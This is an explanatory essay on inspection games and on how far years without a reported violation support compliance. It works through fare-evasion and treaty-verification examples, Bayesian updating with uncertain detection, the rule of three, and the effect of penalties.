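# The inspection game: what a record without reported violations does and does not show

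## What is an inspection game, and how much cheating does it predict?

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether an inspectee follows a rule. The inspectee has a duty to follow the rule but may gain by breaking it, and the inspector has too few people, instruments or visits to check everything. Game theorists built the first inspection games for arms control treaties. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) also lists tax auditing, fare evasion, environmental pollution and homeland security as uses.

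The inspector wants the inspectee to comply, but also wants to avoid the expense of checking. The inspectee wants to violate if nobody checks. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, point out that this conflict separates the subject from ordinary quality control, where a factory sampling its light bulbs has no opponent and the bulbs don't fail more often when nobody tests them. The paper also distinguishes inspection games from search problems, such as a destroyer hunting a submarine, because a submarine breaks no rule by hiding.

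A period has a clean record if no violations were reported. The inspectee may have kept the rule, but it is also possible that nobody inspected, that the inspections missed a violation, or that an inspector found one and never reported it. To tell these explanations apart, we need some idea of how often an inspectee would break the rule under a given level of inspection, which the inspection game gives us.

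### Origins in arms control

The first models of inspection games date from the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) traces the first serious attempts to studies that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned in those years, and cites a 1963 report that the firm Mathematica wrote for the agency.

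Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, had published a short memorandum the year before, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). It considers an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items or events. These might be products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a test ban, any of which could be an earthquake or a hidden explosion. Unlike in textbook sampling theory, somebody may have tampered with the population to lower the chance of detection. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, rather than ACDA, may have funded the study, since Ferguson and Melolidakis list the memorandum as RM-2972-ARPA in *On the Inspection Game*.

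Harold Kuhn soon extended the model to allow more than one intended violation. Michael Maschler dropped the assumption that one side's loss is always the other's gain. That assumption fits arms control badly, because a discovered breach can leave both sides worse off than compliance would have. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) describes a player who has promised to perform a duty and another who may occasionally check that he has done so. Maschler also let the inspector announce a randomised inspection plan in advance, which later authors call inspector leadership. Between 1965 and 1968 he worked with Robert Aumann and Richard Stearns on the dynamics of arms control negotiations, again under an ACDA contract, according to the publisher's synopsis of their collected papers, reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's. Those papers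 became a foundation of the theory of repeated games.

Treaties shaped the research that followed, which *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides into three phases. Until about 1968, theorists concentrated on the test ban and paid less attention to measurement error. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons then turned them towards material accountancy, the bookkeeping of nuclear material, and so towards statistics, because every balance carries some uncertainty. From 1985, they worked on problems raised by the agreements on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, and by what Avenhaus and colleagues call perceived failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), adds auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance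 to the applications.

### The ticket game

Avenhaus explains the basic game with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. In July 1997 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that the city treasurer had complained that fines collected by ticket inspectors covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. The right number of inspectors is not obvious. A single inspector for the whole network would collect fines all day and easily cover his wage, but many passengers would ride free. If inspectors checked everybody, everybody would pay, and a large, expensive staff would collect no fines.

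In the model each trip is a game between the operator, who decides whether to check, and the passenger, who decides whether to pay. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice, and Avenhaus leaves the passenger's conscience out of account. Take a fare of 3, a fine of 60 and a cost of 1.5 for each check (invented figures, for ease of calculation). An evader who meets an inspector pays the fine in place of the fare. The four possible outcomes are then these:

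| | Passenger pays | Passenger evades |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator checks** | operator 1.5, passenger −3 | operator 58.5, passenger −60 |
| **Operator does not check** | operator 3, passenger −3 | operator 0, passenger 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. None of the four cells is an equilibrium, because in each one a player would gain by switching. If the operator checks and the passenger pays, the operator can save 1.5 by not checking. Once he stops, the passenger can save 3 by evading. The operator then does better by checking again, since he gets 58.5 instead of nothing. The passenger, now expecting a check, goes back to paying, which returns them to the first cell.

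In the inspection game, both players need to be unpredictable. A player using a mixed strategy chooses at random, with fixed odds, and a mixed equilibrium is a pair of such strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. A player is willing to randomise between two options only if both are worth the same to him on average; otherwise he would always take the better one. Each side's odds must therefore leave the other side indifferent, and this condition is enough to work out the rates of inspection and cheating.

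Start with the passenger. Paying costs 3 for certain. Evading costs 60 if an inspector comes and nothing if not, so if the operator checks a share p of trips, evading costs 60p on average. The two are equal when

60p = 3, so p = 3/60 = 5%.

In general the inspection rate equals the fare divided by the fine. If the operator checked 4% of trips, evading would cost 2.40 on average and every calculating passenger would evade. At 6% it would cost 3.60, and they would all pay the fare.

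Now the operator. A check costs 1.5 whoever the passenger is, and it brings in 60 if the passenger has not paid. If passengers evade on a share v of trips, a check brings in 60v on average, and it just pays for itself when

60v = 1.5, so v = 1.5/60 = 2.5%.

The violation rate therefore equals the inspection cost divided by the fine. If evasion were 2%, a check would bring in 1.20, less than it costs, and the operator would stop inspecting. The operator would hire more inspectors if evasion were 3%, because a check would then bring in 1.80, more than it costs.

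In 800 trips, say, passengers evade the fare on 20 and inspectors check 40. Evaders are as likely to be checked as anyone else, 1 time in 20, so the inspectors catch 1 of the 20 evaders and the other 19 ride free. The 40 checks cost 60 and the one fine brings in 60, so the inspectors exactly cover their own cost. Twenty tickets would also have cost 60, so the evaders gain nothing on average. The operator's books show one caught evader in 800 trips, though there were 20 evaders.

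Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's money, and this takes some getting used to. If the fare doubled to 6, one might expect more evasion. In the equilibrium the operator doubles the inspection rate to 10% and evasion stays at 2.5%, because the fare does not enter into whether a check pays for itself. (A higher fine would lower both rates, though in this version the operator keeps the fine, and that matters to the result.)

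The 2.5% evasion rate is also a less firm prediction than the 5% inspection rate. When 5% of trips are inspected, a passenger does equally well by always paying, never paying or paying some of the time, so he has no incentive to evade on exactly one trip in 40. The rate stays at 2.5% because the operator reacts whenever it drifts. The figure also doesn't show who is evading, since it could be every passenger on one trip in 40 or one passenger in 40 on every trip.

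Munich allows a rough comparison. Avenhaus reports that the actual inspection rate there came close to the fare divided by the fine. At the equilibrium evasion rate, fines should have covered the cost of the checks, but they covered only half. His explanation is that habitual evaders often recognise the inspectors before they can start checking, and that inspectors do not adjust enough to differences in how often, when and how long people travel. With the example's numbers, the shortfall the treasurer complained about would mean one evader caught per 80 checks, where the model predicts one per 40. The treasurer's accounts would look the same whether passengers evaded half as often as predicted, or evaded as often as predicted but got off the train half the time when they saw an inspector.

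### From violations to reports

A violation has to pass through several steps before it appears in anybody's statistics, and the expected number of reports is a product:

**reports per occasion = violation rate × inspection rate × chance that an inspection finds the breach × chance that the inspector reports the finding**

In the ticket game the last two factors are 1, so the product is 2.5% × 5% = 0.125%, or 1 trip in 800. If any one of the four factors is close to zero, the record will usually be clean. The table below shows the effect of changing one factor at a time over 10,000 trips.

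| Situation | Violation rate | Inspection rate | Inspection finds the breach | Inspector reports it | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket equilibrium | 2.5% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 12.5 |
| Almost everybody pays | 0.01% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 0.05 |
| Almost no checks | 2.5% | 0.02% | 100% | 100% | 0.05 |
| Evaders slip away in time | 2.5% | 5% | 0.4% | 100% | 0.05 |
| Inspectors let evaders off | 2.5% | 5% | 100% | 0.4% | 0.05 |

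With an expected count of 0.05, about 95 periods in 100 pass without a single report. Where almost everybody pays, there has been one unpaid trip in the 10,000. In each of the three rows below it there have been 250. (The rows are plain arithmetic and not equilibria: a passenger who knew how weak the checks were would evade far more often than one trip in 40.)

Each factor in the formula must be measured for the occasions when somebody breaks the rule, because an average over all occasions can mislead. If an operator checks 5% of all trips but no night buses, and the evaders ride the night buses, the relevant inspection rate is zero. Avenhaus notes that inspectors in arms control solve the same problem by dividing sites into classes and inspecting most where a violation would be most profitable, which is also where violations concentrate.

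The formula also leaves out false alarms, which are findings of violation against a party that complied. A real record may therefore contain reports even if nobody broke the rule.

### Gain, loss and detection probability

To compare buses with treaties or tax returns, we can replace fares and fines with three more general quantities. Compared with complying, the inspectee gains G from an undetected violation and loses L from a detected one. The detection probability D is the chance that inspection detects a violation in a given period. It equals the inspection rate times the chance that an inspection finds the violation.

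For the passenger G is 3, the fare he saves. L is 57 and not 60, because he would have paid 3 anyway. Violating and complying are equally good when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

(1 − D) × G = D × L, so D = G/(G + L).

With the ticket numbers, this gives 3/(3 + 57) = 3/60, which is again the fare divided by the fine. This value of D is the deterrence threshold. Above it, the expected loss from violating is greater than the expected gain.

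In the ticket game every check of an evader succeeds. Real inspections miss things, and Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give the equilibrium for an inspector who finds an existing violation only with probability λ. In the symbols used here,

inspection rate = G / (λ(G + L)) and violation rate = c / (λ(G + L)),

where c is the cost of an inspection. Multiply the inspection rate by λ and the result is G/(G + L) again. A less effective inspector has to inspect more often, and in equilibrium inspects exactly so much more often that D stays where it was.

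Suppose the Munich inspectors miss half the evaders they check. The inspection rate then doubles from 5% to 10%, and inspectors still catch 1 evader in 20. The violation rate also doubles, from 2.5% to 5%, because a check that succeeds half the time covers its cost only if there are twice as many evaders to find. Reports therefore rise from 1 trip in 800 to 1 in 400, and an observer who judged the inspectors by how many evaders they caught would conclude that they had improved. This holds only if the operator can afford the extra checks. With a fixed staff, D would fall below the threshold, and the model predicts that everybody would stop paying.

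The same reasoning can lead to a prediction of very little cheating or a great deal, depending on the payoffs. In the simplest example that Kolokoltsov and colleagues give, an inspectee gains 2 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from a detected one. Inspecting leaves the inspector 1 worse off than not inspecting if the inspectee has complied, and 3 better off if the inspectee has violated. The same method as before gives an inspection rate of two thirds and a violation rate of one quarter, so the inspector catches a violator on one occasion in six.

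The violation rate stays above zero in all these games because inspecting a party that complies costs something. In a treaty model by Avenhaus, an international authority can verify a state at no cost and never raises a false alarm, so it has no reason to stop verifying. If its inspections are good enough, the model predicts that the state will always comply.

He then adds false alarms, which hurt both sides, and some cheating comes back. Even if the state prefers to comply whenever the authority inspects, the authority now has a reason not to inspect a compliant state, and the circle of the ticket game starts again. The state violates with a probability v that satisfies

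1/v = 1 + (S/E) × (detection chance / false alarm chance),

where S is the harm that the authority avoids by detecting a violation and E is what a false alarm costs it. Say that S is 20 times E, that inspections detect half of all violations, and that 5% of inspections of a compliant state end in a false alarm. Then 1/v is 1 + 20 × 10 = 201, and the state cheats about once in 200 occasions. False alarms here do the work that wages did on the buses.

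### What the model takes for granted

All of these results assume that both players know the payoffs. This is nearly true on a bus, where the fare and the fine are posted, but much less true of a treaty, because nobody outside a government knows what a secret weapon would be worth to it. In his foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger, Akira Okada separates the problem of detecting a violation from the problem of deterring one. If we assume that the inspectee will violate and ask only how to catch him soonest, the best strategies depend on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. To work out whether inspection will deter him at all, we also have to include what he wants, which Okada counts as a political parameter. An engineer can measure λ, but we can only guess G for a foreign ministry, and the predicted inspection rate is no more reliable than that guess.

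The results also assume that the players calculate, but this assumption can be relaxed. Kolokoltsov and colleagues replace the calculating inspectee with a large population of people who occasionally copy whoever seems to be doing better. Violators do better than compliers, on average, exactly when D is below G/(G + L), so violation spreads below that threshold and shrinks above it. Avenhaus modelled passengers who own a monthly ticket but have left it at home, and found that forgetfulness also makes little difference.

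The most disputed assumption is that the rule is worth breaking. Avenhaus writes that arms control officials and political scientists have often objected that game theorists always assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. To a diplomat this can sound like an accusation. He answers that the officials themselves would like to say that states will comply if verification is done properly, and that this is a claim about an equilibrium. Establishing it requires working out what a state would get by cheating, so the model has to include that possibility.

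This seems right as a defence of the method, but it does not show how many states are tempted to cheat. The model cannot show that either, because G is an assumption. If G is zero or less, the inspectee complies whatever the inspector does, and an inspector who knows this saves the cost of inspecting. The record is then clean, but it would also be clean if the inspector were wrong about G and never inspected.

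## How far should years without a reported violation change our beliefs?

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a state is breaking a treaty, and ten years then pass without a reported violation. Her estimate should fall, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows by how much. The estimate falls almost to zero if detection is good but hardly changes if detection is weak. If she doesn't know how good detection is, her estimate may never fall below a certain level, however many years pass without a reported violation.

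### Bayes' rule for a clean record

The analyst's 30% is her prior, the probability she holds before she sees the record. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the party violates divided by the probability that it complies. Her odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Bayes' rule is then

**odds after the record = odds before it × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record if the party violates, divided by its probability if the party complies. A ratio of 1 leaves our beliefs unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the party complies.

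Assume for now that inspectors never raise false alarms, and that the party either violates in every period or never does. A party that complies is then certain to have a clean record. A violator escapes in any one period with probability 1 − D, where D is the detection probability. If each period brings a fresh and equally good chance of catching it, the violator escapes T times in a row with probability (1 − D)^T, so

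**likelihood ratio after T clean periods = (1 − D)^T**

With D = 0.5 and ten clean years, the ratio is 1/1,024. The odds drop from 0.43 to 0.0004, and the probability of violation is about 0.04%. With D = 0.05, the ratio is about 0.60, and the probability is still about 20%. With D = 0, the ratio is 1, and the analyst's estimate stays at 30% however many clean years pass.

| Detection probability per year | After 1 clean year | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
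|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.6% | 1.3% | 0.04% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 27.8% | 20.2% | 13.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.05 | 28.9% | 24.9% | 20.4% | 13.3% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

An inspector with D = 0.05 would need about 135 clean years to justify the confidence that D = 0.5 gives in ten.

Official descriptions of verification have sometimes been too coarse for this calculation. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, recalls how Harold Brown, the US Secretary of Defense, described the ratings that American intelligence agencies used in 1979. A detection probability of 90% or more was rated "high confidence", 10% to 50% was "low", and anything under 10% was "very low". If we read these as yearly figures, ten clean years under "low" verification could leave our analyst's probability of a violation at 13% or 0.04%, depending on whether the yearly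 chance of detection was 10% or 50%.

The conclusion also depends on the prior. O'Neill points out that an analyst who has always believed in the other side's good faith and one who has always distrusted it can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and both be reasoning correctly. Suppose the first starts with a 5% probability that the other side is violating and the second with 80%. After ten clean years with D = 0.05, their probabilities are 3% and 71%, so they still disagree widely. With D = 0.5, both are below half a percent.

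False alarms further weaken the evidence from a clean record. If a complying party has a chance f of drawing a false alarm in each period, it has a clean period with probability 1 − f, and the likelihood ratio for one clean period becomes (1 − D)/(1 − f). O'Neill considers an indicator that signals guilt in 30% of cases where the state has cheated and 20% of cases where it has not. The likelihood ratio for an "innocent" reading is then 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. In his game the state cheats with a probability of 53%, and an innocent reading lowers that only to 50%. A better indicator signals guilt for 76% of violations and 10% of compliant behaviour, which gives a ratio of 0.27. An innocent reading from this indicator leaves a 3% chance of violation, but that is mostly because the prior is lower, as the state cheats only 12% of the time when it faces the better indicator.

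O'Neill also objects to "detection-talk", his term for speaking as if verification either detects a violation or does not. Evidence comes in degrees, and the observing government decides how much it needs before it accuses anyone. A government that raises this threshold makes fewer false accusations but misses more violations. It therefore reports fewer violations even if the other side's behaviour doesn't change, so the D in the formula must be the detection probability at the threshold the government actually uses.

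The formula above assumes that a party either violates regardless of inspection or always complies. In *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, Weissenberger (1991) adds a third kind of partner, one that would like to violate but that good verification can deter. The inspector doesn't know which of the three he faces. Weissenberger shows that if the deterrable kind is probable enough, the inspector should design his system around the partner's reaction, and otherwise he should treat the partner's conduct as given.

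A party whose conduct is fixed may still violate in only a random share v of the years. The likelihood ratio is then (1 − vD)^T, which depends on v and D only through their product. A state that cheats one year in ten under an inspector with D = 0.5 is as likely to have a clean record as a state that cheats every year under an inspector with D = 0.05. In either case, the analyst who started at 30% would end at 20%.

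### When nobody knows the detection probability

The calculation so far treats D as a known number. Suppose instead that the analyst thinks the detector is equally likely to work, with D = 0.5, or to be blind, with D = 0, perhaps because all the sensors are at the wrong site. Suppose too that whether the detector works has nothing to do with whether the party violates. The table shows how the probabilities of the four possible situations change as clean years add up.

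| Situation | At the start | After 1 clean year | After 10 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies, detector works | 35% | 37.8% | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| Complies, detector blind | 35% | 37.8% | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| Violates, detector works | 15% | 8.1% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Violates, detector blind | 15% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

Only one of the four situations, a violator under a working detector, can produce a report, and ten years without one practically rule it out. The other three always produce a clean record, so their probabilities rise in proportion to their earlier values. The probability of violation falls from 30% towards 17.6% (0.15/0.85) but never below it, while the probability that the detector is blind rises from 50% to about 59% (0.50/0.85).

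If the detector is blind, the analyst has learned nothing about the party and should still put the chance of violation at 30%. If it works, ten years without a report leave almost no chance of violation. Multiplying the 59% chance that the detector is blind by 30% therefore gives an overall chance of violation of about 17.6%.

The extra years can't remove the doubt because a compliant party and a violator under a blind detector produce the same record. The likelihood ratio between them is 1 each year, so it stays at 1 however many years are added. Even an endless clean record from this detector only lowers the analyst's probability of a violation from 30% to 17.6%, the same drop she would get from one clean year with a detector known to catch half of all violations. To learn more, she needs evidence that would come out differently if the detector were blind, such as a real violation it caught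 elsewhere or a breach planted to test it.

For a prior p and a probability q that the detector is blind, the lowest level that the probability of violation can approach is

**pq / (1 − p + pq)**

With the prior still at 30%, cutting the chance that the detector is blind from 50% to 10% lowers this floor from 17.6% to about 4%, and cutting it to 1% lowers the floor to about 0.4%. After about ten years, the analyst learns more from an hour spent finding out whether the detector works than from another decade without a reported violation.

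In the example the detector is the same one throughout, so the analyst has to work out the chance of a clean record separately for each possible D and then average the results. Putting the average of the two possible values, D = 0.25, into the original formula would wrongly give 2.4% after ten years and about 0.1% after twenty. Those figures would be right only if D were drawn anew each year, so that a detector that didn't work last year had an even chance of working this year.

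The floor disappears if the detector is very bad but not useless. With D = 0.01 in place of D = 0, the probability of violation eventually falls to zero. But it is still about 16% after ten clean years and 7% after a hundred, so the difference would matter little to anyone who has to decide within a lifetime. The analyst learns more from a clean record if she considers every value of D between 0 and 1 equally likely. The likelihood ratio is then 1/(T + 1), and ten clean years leave her with a 3.8% probability of violation. That is far lower than the earlier 17.6%, but about 90 times the 0.04% she would reach if she knew that D was 0.5, the average value of D in this case.

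### The rule of three

It is often more useful to ask how frequently a party breaks the rule than whether it does so at all. Medical statisticians have a quick answer for records with no bad events. After n independent trials without an event, 3/n is an approximate upper 95% confidence bound on the event's probability. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand gave this answer in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, two years after Thomas Louis published a note on the same problem.

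The rule assumes that every check finds any breach there is. If the violation rate is v, the probability that n checks all come up clean is then (1 − v)^n, which is close to e^(−nv) when v is small. This probability is 5% when nv is about 3, so v is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n clean checks in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons, who were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. It advises using the rule when there are more than 30 cases. If there are no deaths in 300 operations, the rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the death rate.

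A surgeon notices when a patient dies, but an inspector may miss a breach. For a check that has actually taken place, D is just the chance that it finds a breach that is there. The chance of a report from one check is then vD, and the same derivation gives

**upper 95% bound on the violation rate ≈ 3/(nD)**

If each check finds only one breach in ten (D = 0.1), 300 clean checks give a bound of 10% instead of 1%, the same as 30 clean checks with perfect detection. With D = 0.01, the bound is 100%, which excludes nothing, because a party that broke the rule on all 300 occasions would still have about a 5% chance of a clean record.

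The ten clean years in the earlier example also establish little about occasional cheating. Ten years is too few for the approximation, but the exact formula with D = 0.5 gives an upper bound of about 52%. A state that cheated in half of the years would still have a clean record about 6% of the time. The record is therefore compatible with cheating that often, even though it leaves only a 0.04% chance that the state cheats every year.

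An upper bound is also different from a belief about the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, return to an example from the 1983 article. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old agent, while the observed frequency is zero. Neither number is sensible for a doctor choosing between the two agents.

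Winkler and colleagues therefore start from a prior. They suppose that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the expected risk is 0.022% and the 95% upper limit is 0.11%. They also tried priors meant to represent having no information, which gave upper limits from near zero to 1.8%. In most problems the choice among such priors hardly affects the answer, but it matters here because a record without events contains so little information. Anyone who uses a clean record to estimate the probability of a violation should therefore state the prior.

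Winkler and colleagues began their work with the case of Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them (Smith). She was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a trial screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Because the programme had never produced a false alarm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 for the false alarm rate. At that rate, the chance that Casey had the disorder was below 2%, whereas a rate of zero would make it 100%. Using a prior chosen after consulting medical experts, they put the chance at about 5%. The upper bound therefore made the illness seem less likely than it was, although it looked like the cautious choice.

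An inspectorate that receives its first alarm after years without any is in the same position. If it assumes the highest false alarm rate consistent with the clean record, it may dismiss a real violation. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives a related warning that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism beyond the stated 5%. An inspector would run into this problem by putting a worst-case value of D into 3/(nD) and still calling the result a 95% bound.

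### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

A clean record can count in a party's favour, so the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is not literally true. Statisticians and politicians often repeat it. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used it about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction at a press conference in June 2002.

The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan in a 2009 paper using the law of likelihood, the principle that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. If a violation makes a report more likely, it makes silence less likely, since the two chances add up to 1. Silence therefore favours compliance. An essay on the site Read the Sequences reaches the same result from the principle that today's probability must be a weighted average of the probabilities we might hold tomorrow. With the 30% prior and one year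 of inspection at D = 0.5, there is a 15% chance of a report, which would raise the probability of violation to 100%. There is an 85% chance of silence, which must lower the probability to 17.6% for the average to be 30%.

If there are no false alarms, a clean record is some evidence of compliance whenever D is above zero, and is uninformative only when D is exactly zero. If there are false alarms, the record is uninformative when D equals the false alarm rate, because violators and compliers then draw reports equally often. In all other cases, we have to ask how informative the record is. Sober therefore reads the slogan charitably, as a claim that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. This is a fair description at D = 0.001, where ten clean years lower the analyst's estimate from 30% to 29.8%.

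In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) sets out what must be true for a failure to find evidence to count against a hypothesis. The hypothesis must not already be certain, the evidence must be more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the reasoner must take account of everything else she knows. In one of his examples, if there are no bear tracks in the snow outside a cabin, probably no bear has visited. But if a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying there, the snow will be smooth whether or not a bear came. Someone who stays indoors also learns nothing from seeing no tracks, because she would see none in either case.

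The friend in Stephens's example is an unusual case, but in an inspection game the violator itself has good reason to hide the evidence. D must therefore be the chance of catching a violator who is trying to hide. O'Neill makes a similar point about seismic monitoring. Scientists can measure how well it recognises past nuclear explosions, but nobody was trying to conceal those.

Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, accepts Sober's argument about the direction of the evidence but concludes that agreement on the direction is worthless without some agreement on how strong the evidence is. He imagines an expedition that digs for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. Finding one would show that the form existed, however likely the find was. If the expedition finds none, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely it was to find a fossil if the form did exist.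 That depends on where the animals lived, how they died and where the expedition dug, and scientists will disagree about all of these. They then can't tell whether the form never existed or whether they "have not looked nearly hard enough".

The same asymmetry holds for inspections. Without false alarms, one report proves a violation whatever D is, but we can't say how much weight a clean record deserves without a value for D. The record is still useful if the parties to an argument agree only on a minimum for D. If they all accept that D is at least 0.2 per year, they must also accept that ten clean years lower a 30% prior to 4.4% or less. Strevens's objection applies fully when some of them can reasonably believe that D is close to zero, as with the detector that might be blind.

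Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, doubts that probabilities explain how scientists use missing evidence. He says that on the usual view, an absence counts as evidence when we would strongly expect to find something. Geologists who study the distant past rarely have such expectations, yet they appeal to absences all the time. Brewer argues that they are right to do so because an absence gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. Sober's treatment avoids part of this criticism because it counts the absence of something only weakly expected as weak evidence. Brewer's suggestion also fits the case of the detector that might be blind. Each year without a reported violation makes blindness slightly more probable, which gives the analyst a reason to test the detector.

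## Can zero reports result from both strong and weak detection?

The analyst in the last section should have considered how good the detector was when choosing her prior, because an inspectee that weighs its gains against its losses will respond to the detector. Strong detection makes the expected losses from violating larger than the gains, so the inspectee complies and there is nothing to report. Reports also fall to zero without any detection, because the inspectee gains by violating and nobody finds out. They are most frequent somewhere between these extremes.

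### One state under a treaty

Take the treaty model by Avenhaus, in which verification is free and there are, for the moment, no false alarms. As in the ticket game, the inspectee complies when D is above the deterrence threshold:

**D > G/(G + L)**

Here a treaty and its technology fix D in advance, whereas the Munich operator kept adjusting the number of checks. Suppose that a secret weapon is worth 4 to the state and that the state loses 1 if it is detected. The threshold is then 0.8. On the bus, where the fine was 20 times the fare, catching one evader in 20 was enough to deter evasion.

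When the detection probability D is 0.85, the state complies and the record stays clean. At D = 0.75 it violates every year, and the authority catches it in three years out of four. At D = 0.05 it also violates every year, but it has a 60% chance of going ten years without a report. An analyst who knows the payoffs can therefore conclude from a long clean record only that D is either above 0.8 or close to zero. If she can establish that D is above 0.8, she can predict compliance without the record.

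Weissenberger notes that the inspector's payoff drops abruptly where deterrence fails, so a small error in setting up the system can cause a large loss, and he thinks it natural to leave some margin. An authority that underestimated G and settled for D = 0.82 would face a violation every year if the weapon were really worth 5, because the threshold would then be 0.83. It would find out quickly, since it would catch about four violations in five. An authority with D = 0.05 that wrongly believed the state had no interest in cheating could remain wrong for decades.

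### Many inspectees with different gains

A tax office or an environmental agency deals with many inspectees, some more tempted than others. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that detection costs each of them 1 and that the gain from an undetected violation is spread evenly between 0 and 4. All of them know D. An inspectee violates if its gain is more than D/(1 − D), so for any D up to 0.8

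**share violating = 1 − D/(4(1 − D))**

Multiplying this share by D gives the share that inspectors catch.

| Detection probability | Violate | Violate and are caught | Violate undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 9.7% | 87.5% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 27% | 62.5% |
| 0.55 | 69% | 38% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 29% | 12.5% |
| 0.778 | 12% | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| 0.8 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

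The agency reports almost the same number of violators at D = 0.1, where nearly everybody breaks the rule, as at D = 0.778, where about one inspectee in eight does. Lower report rates are just as ambiguous. A rate of 1% could come from D = 0.01, where almost everybody violates, or from D = 0.798, where about 1% do.

The table also shows why a rise in reports need not be bad news. If the agency raises D from 0.1 to 0.3, it catches nearly three times as many violators, even though fewer inspectees are violating. Undetected violations fall steadily as D rises, but an agency's own records don't show them. An agency that doesn't know which side of the peak in reports it is on could raise D a little and wait for inspectees to notice. In this example, reports would then rise if detection had been weak and fall if it had been strong.

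The exact figures depend on the assumption that gains are evenly spread. If some inspectees gain far more than 4, a few will still violate at D = 0.8, and reports will reach zero only as D approaches 1. If many have nothing to gain, the share violating starts below 100%. In both cases, reports are zero when D is zero and fall again once D is high enough to deter nearly everyone.

### Heavier penalties

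Raising the penalty also makes the record cleaner, though it may not reduce the number of violations. In the ticket game the fare was 3, the fine 60 and the cost of a check 1.5, which gave an inspection rate of 5% and an evasion rate of 2.5%. Suppose the city doubles the fine to 120. An inspection rate of 3/120, or 2.5%, is enough to make passengers indifferent between paying and evading. The operator keeps the fines, so a check pays for itself once 1.5/120, or 1.25%, of passengers evade. Both rates halve, so the number of evaders caught falls to a quarter of its earlier level.

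Now suppose that the fines go to the city treasury and the operator receives a fixed credit of 60 for each evader its inspectors catch. A check still pays for itself at 2.5% evasion, whatever the fine is. If the fine doubles, the operator halves its checks and passengers evade as often as before, so the number of recorded violations falls by half.

| | Trips checked | Trips evaded | Evaders caught |
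|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 5% | 2.5% | 1 trip in 800 |
| Fine doubled, operator keeps it | 2.5% | 1.25% | 1 in 3,200 |
| Fine doubled, credit stays at 60 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1 in 1,600 |
| Fine stays at 60, credit doubled | 5% | 1.25% | 1 in 1,600 |

The last two rows have the same number of reports, but only the last has less evasion. In both rows, changing one side's incentives changes only the other side's behaviour. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) calls this the strategic incentive effect.

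The best-known statement of the penalty paradox comes from Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*. Someone without an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, because the weather does not respond to his plans. A driver in a hurry who treats the police in the same way commits what Tsebelis calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. The police do respond, since they would rather enforce the law when people break it and save themselves the trouble when people don't. In the mixed equilibrium the violation rate is

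**s/(s + e)**

where s is what the police save by not enforcing the law against people who obey it, and e is what they gain by enforcing it against people who don't. The penalty appears in neither term, so raising it leaves the violation rate where it was and lowers the rate of enforcement.

After a penalty rises, people violate less at first, but the police notice and relax their enforcement, and violations return to their old level. In Tsebelis's model, welfare policies that make a law-abiding life more attractive also end up reducing only the amount of policing. He extends the argument to regulated firms, economic sanctions and subordinates in a hierarchy. On this view, the way to reduce violations is to change the monitors' payoffs.

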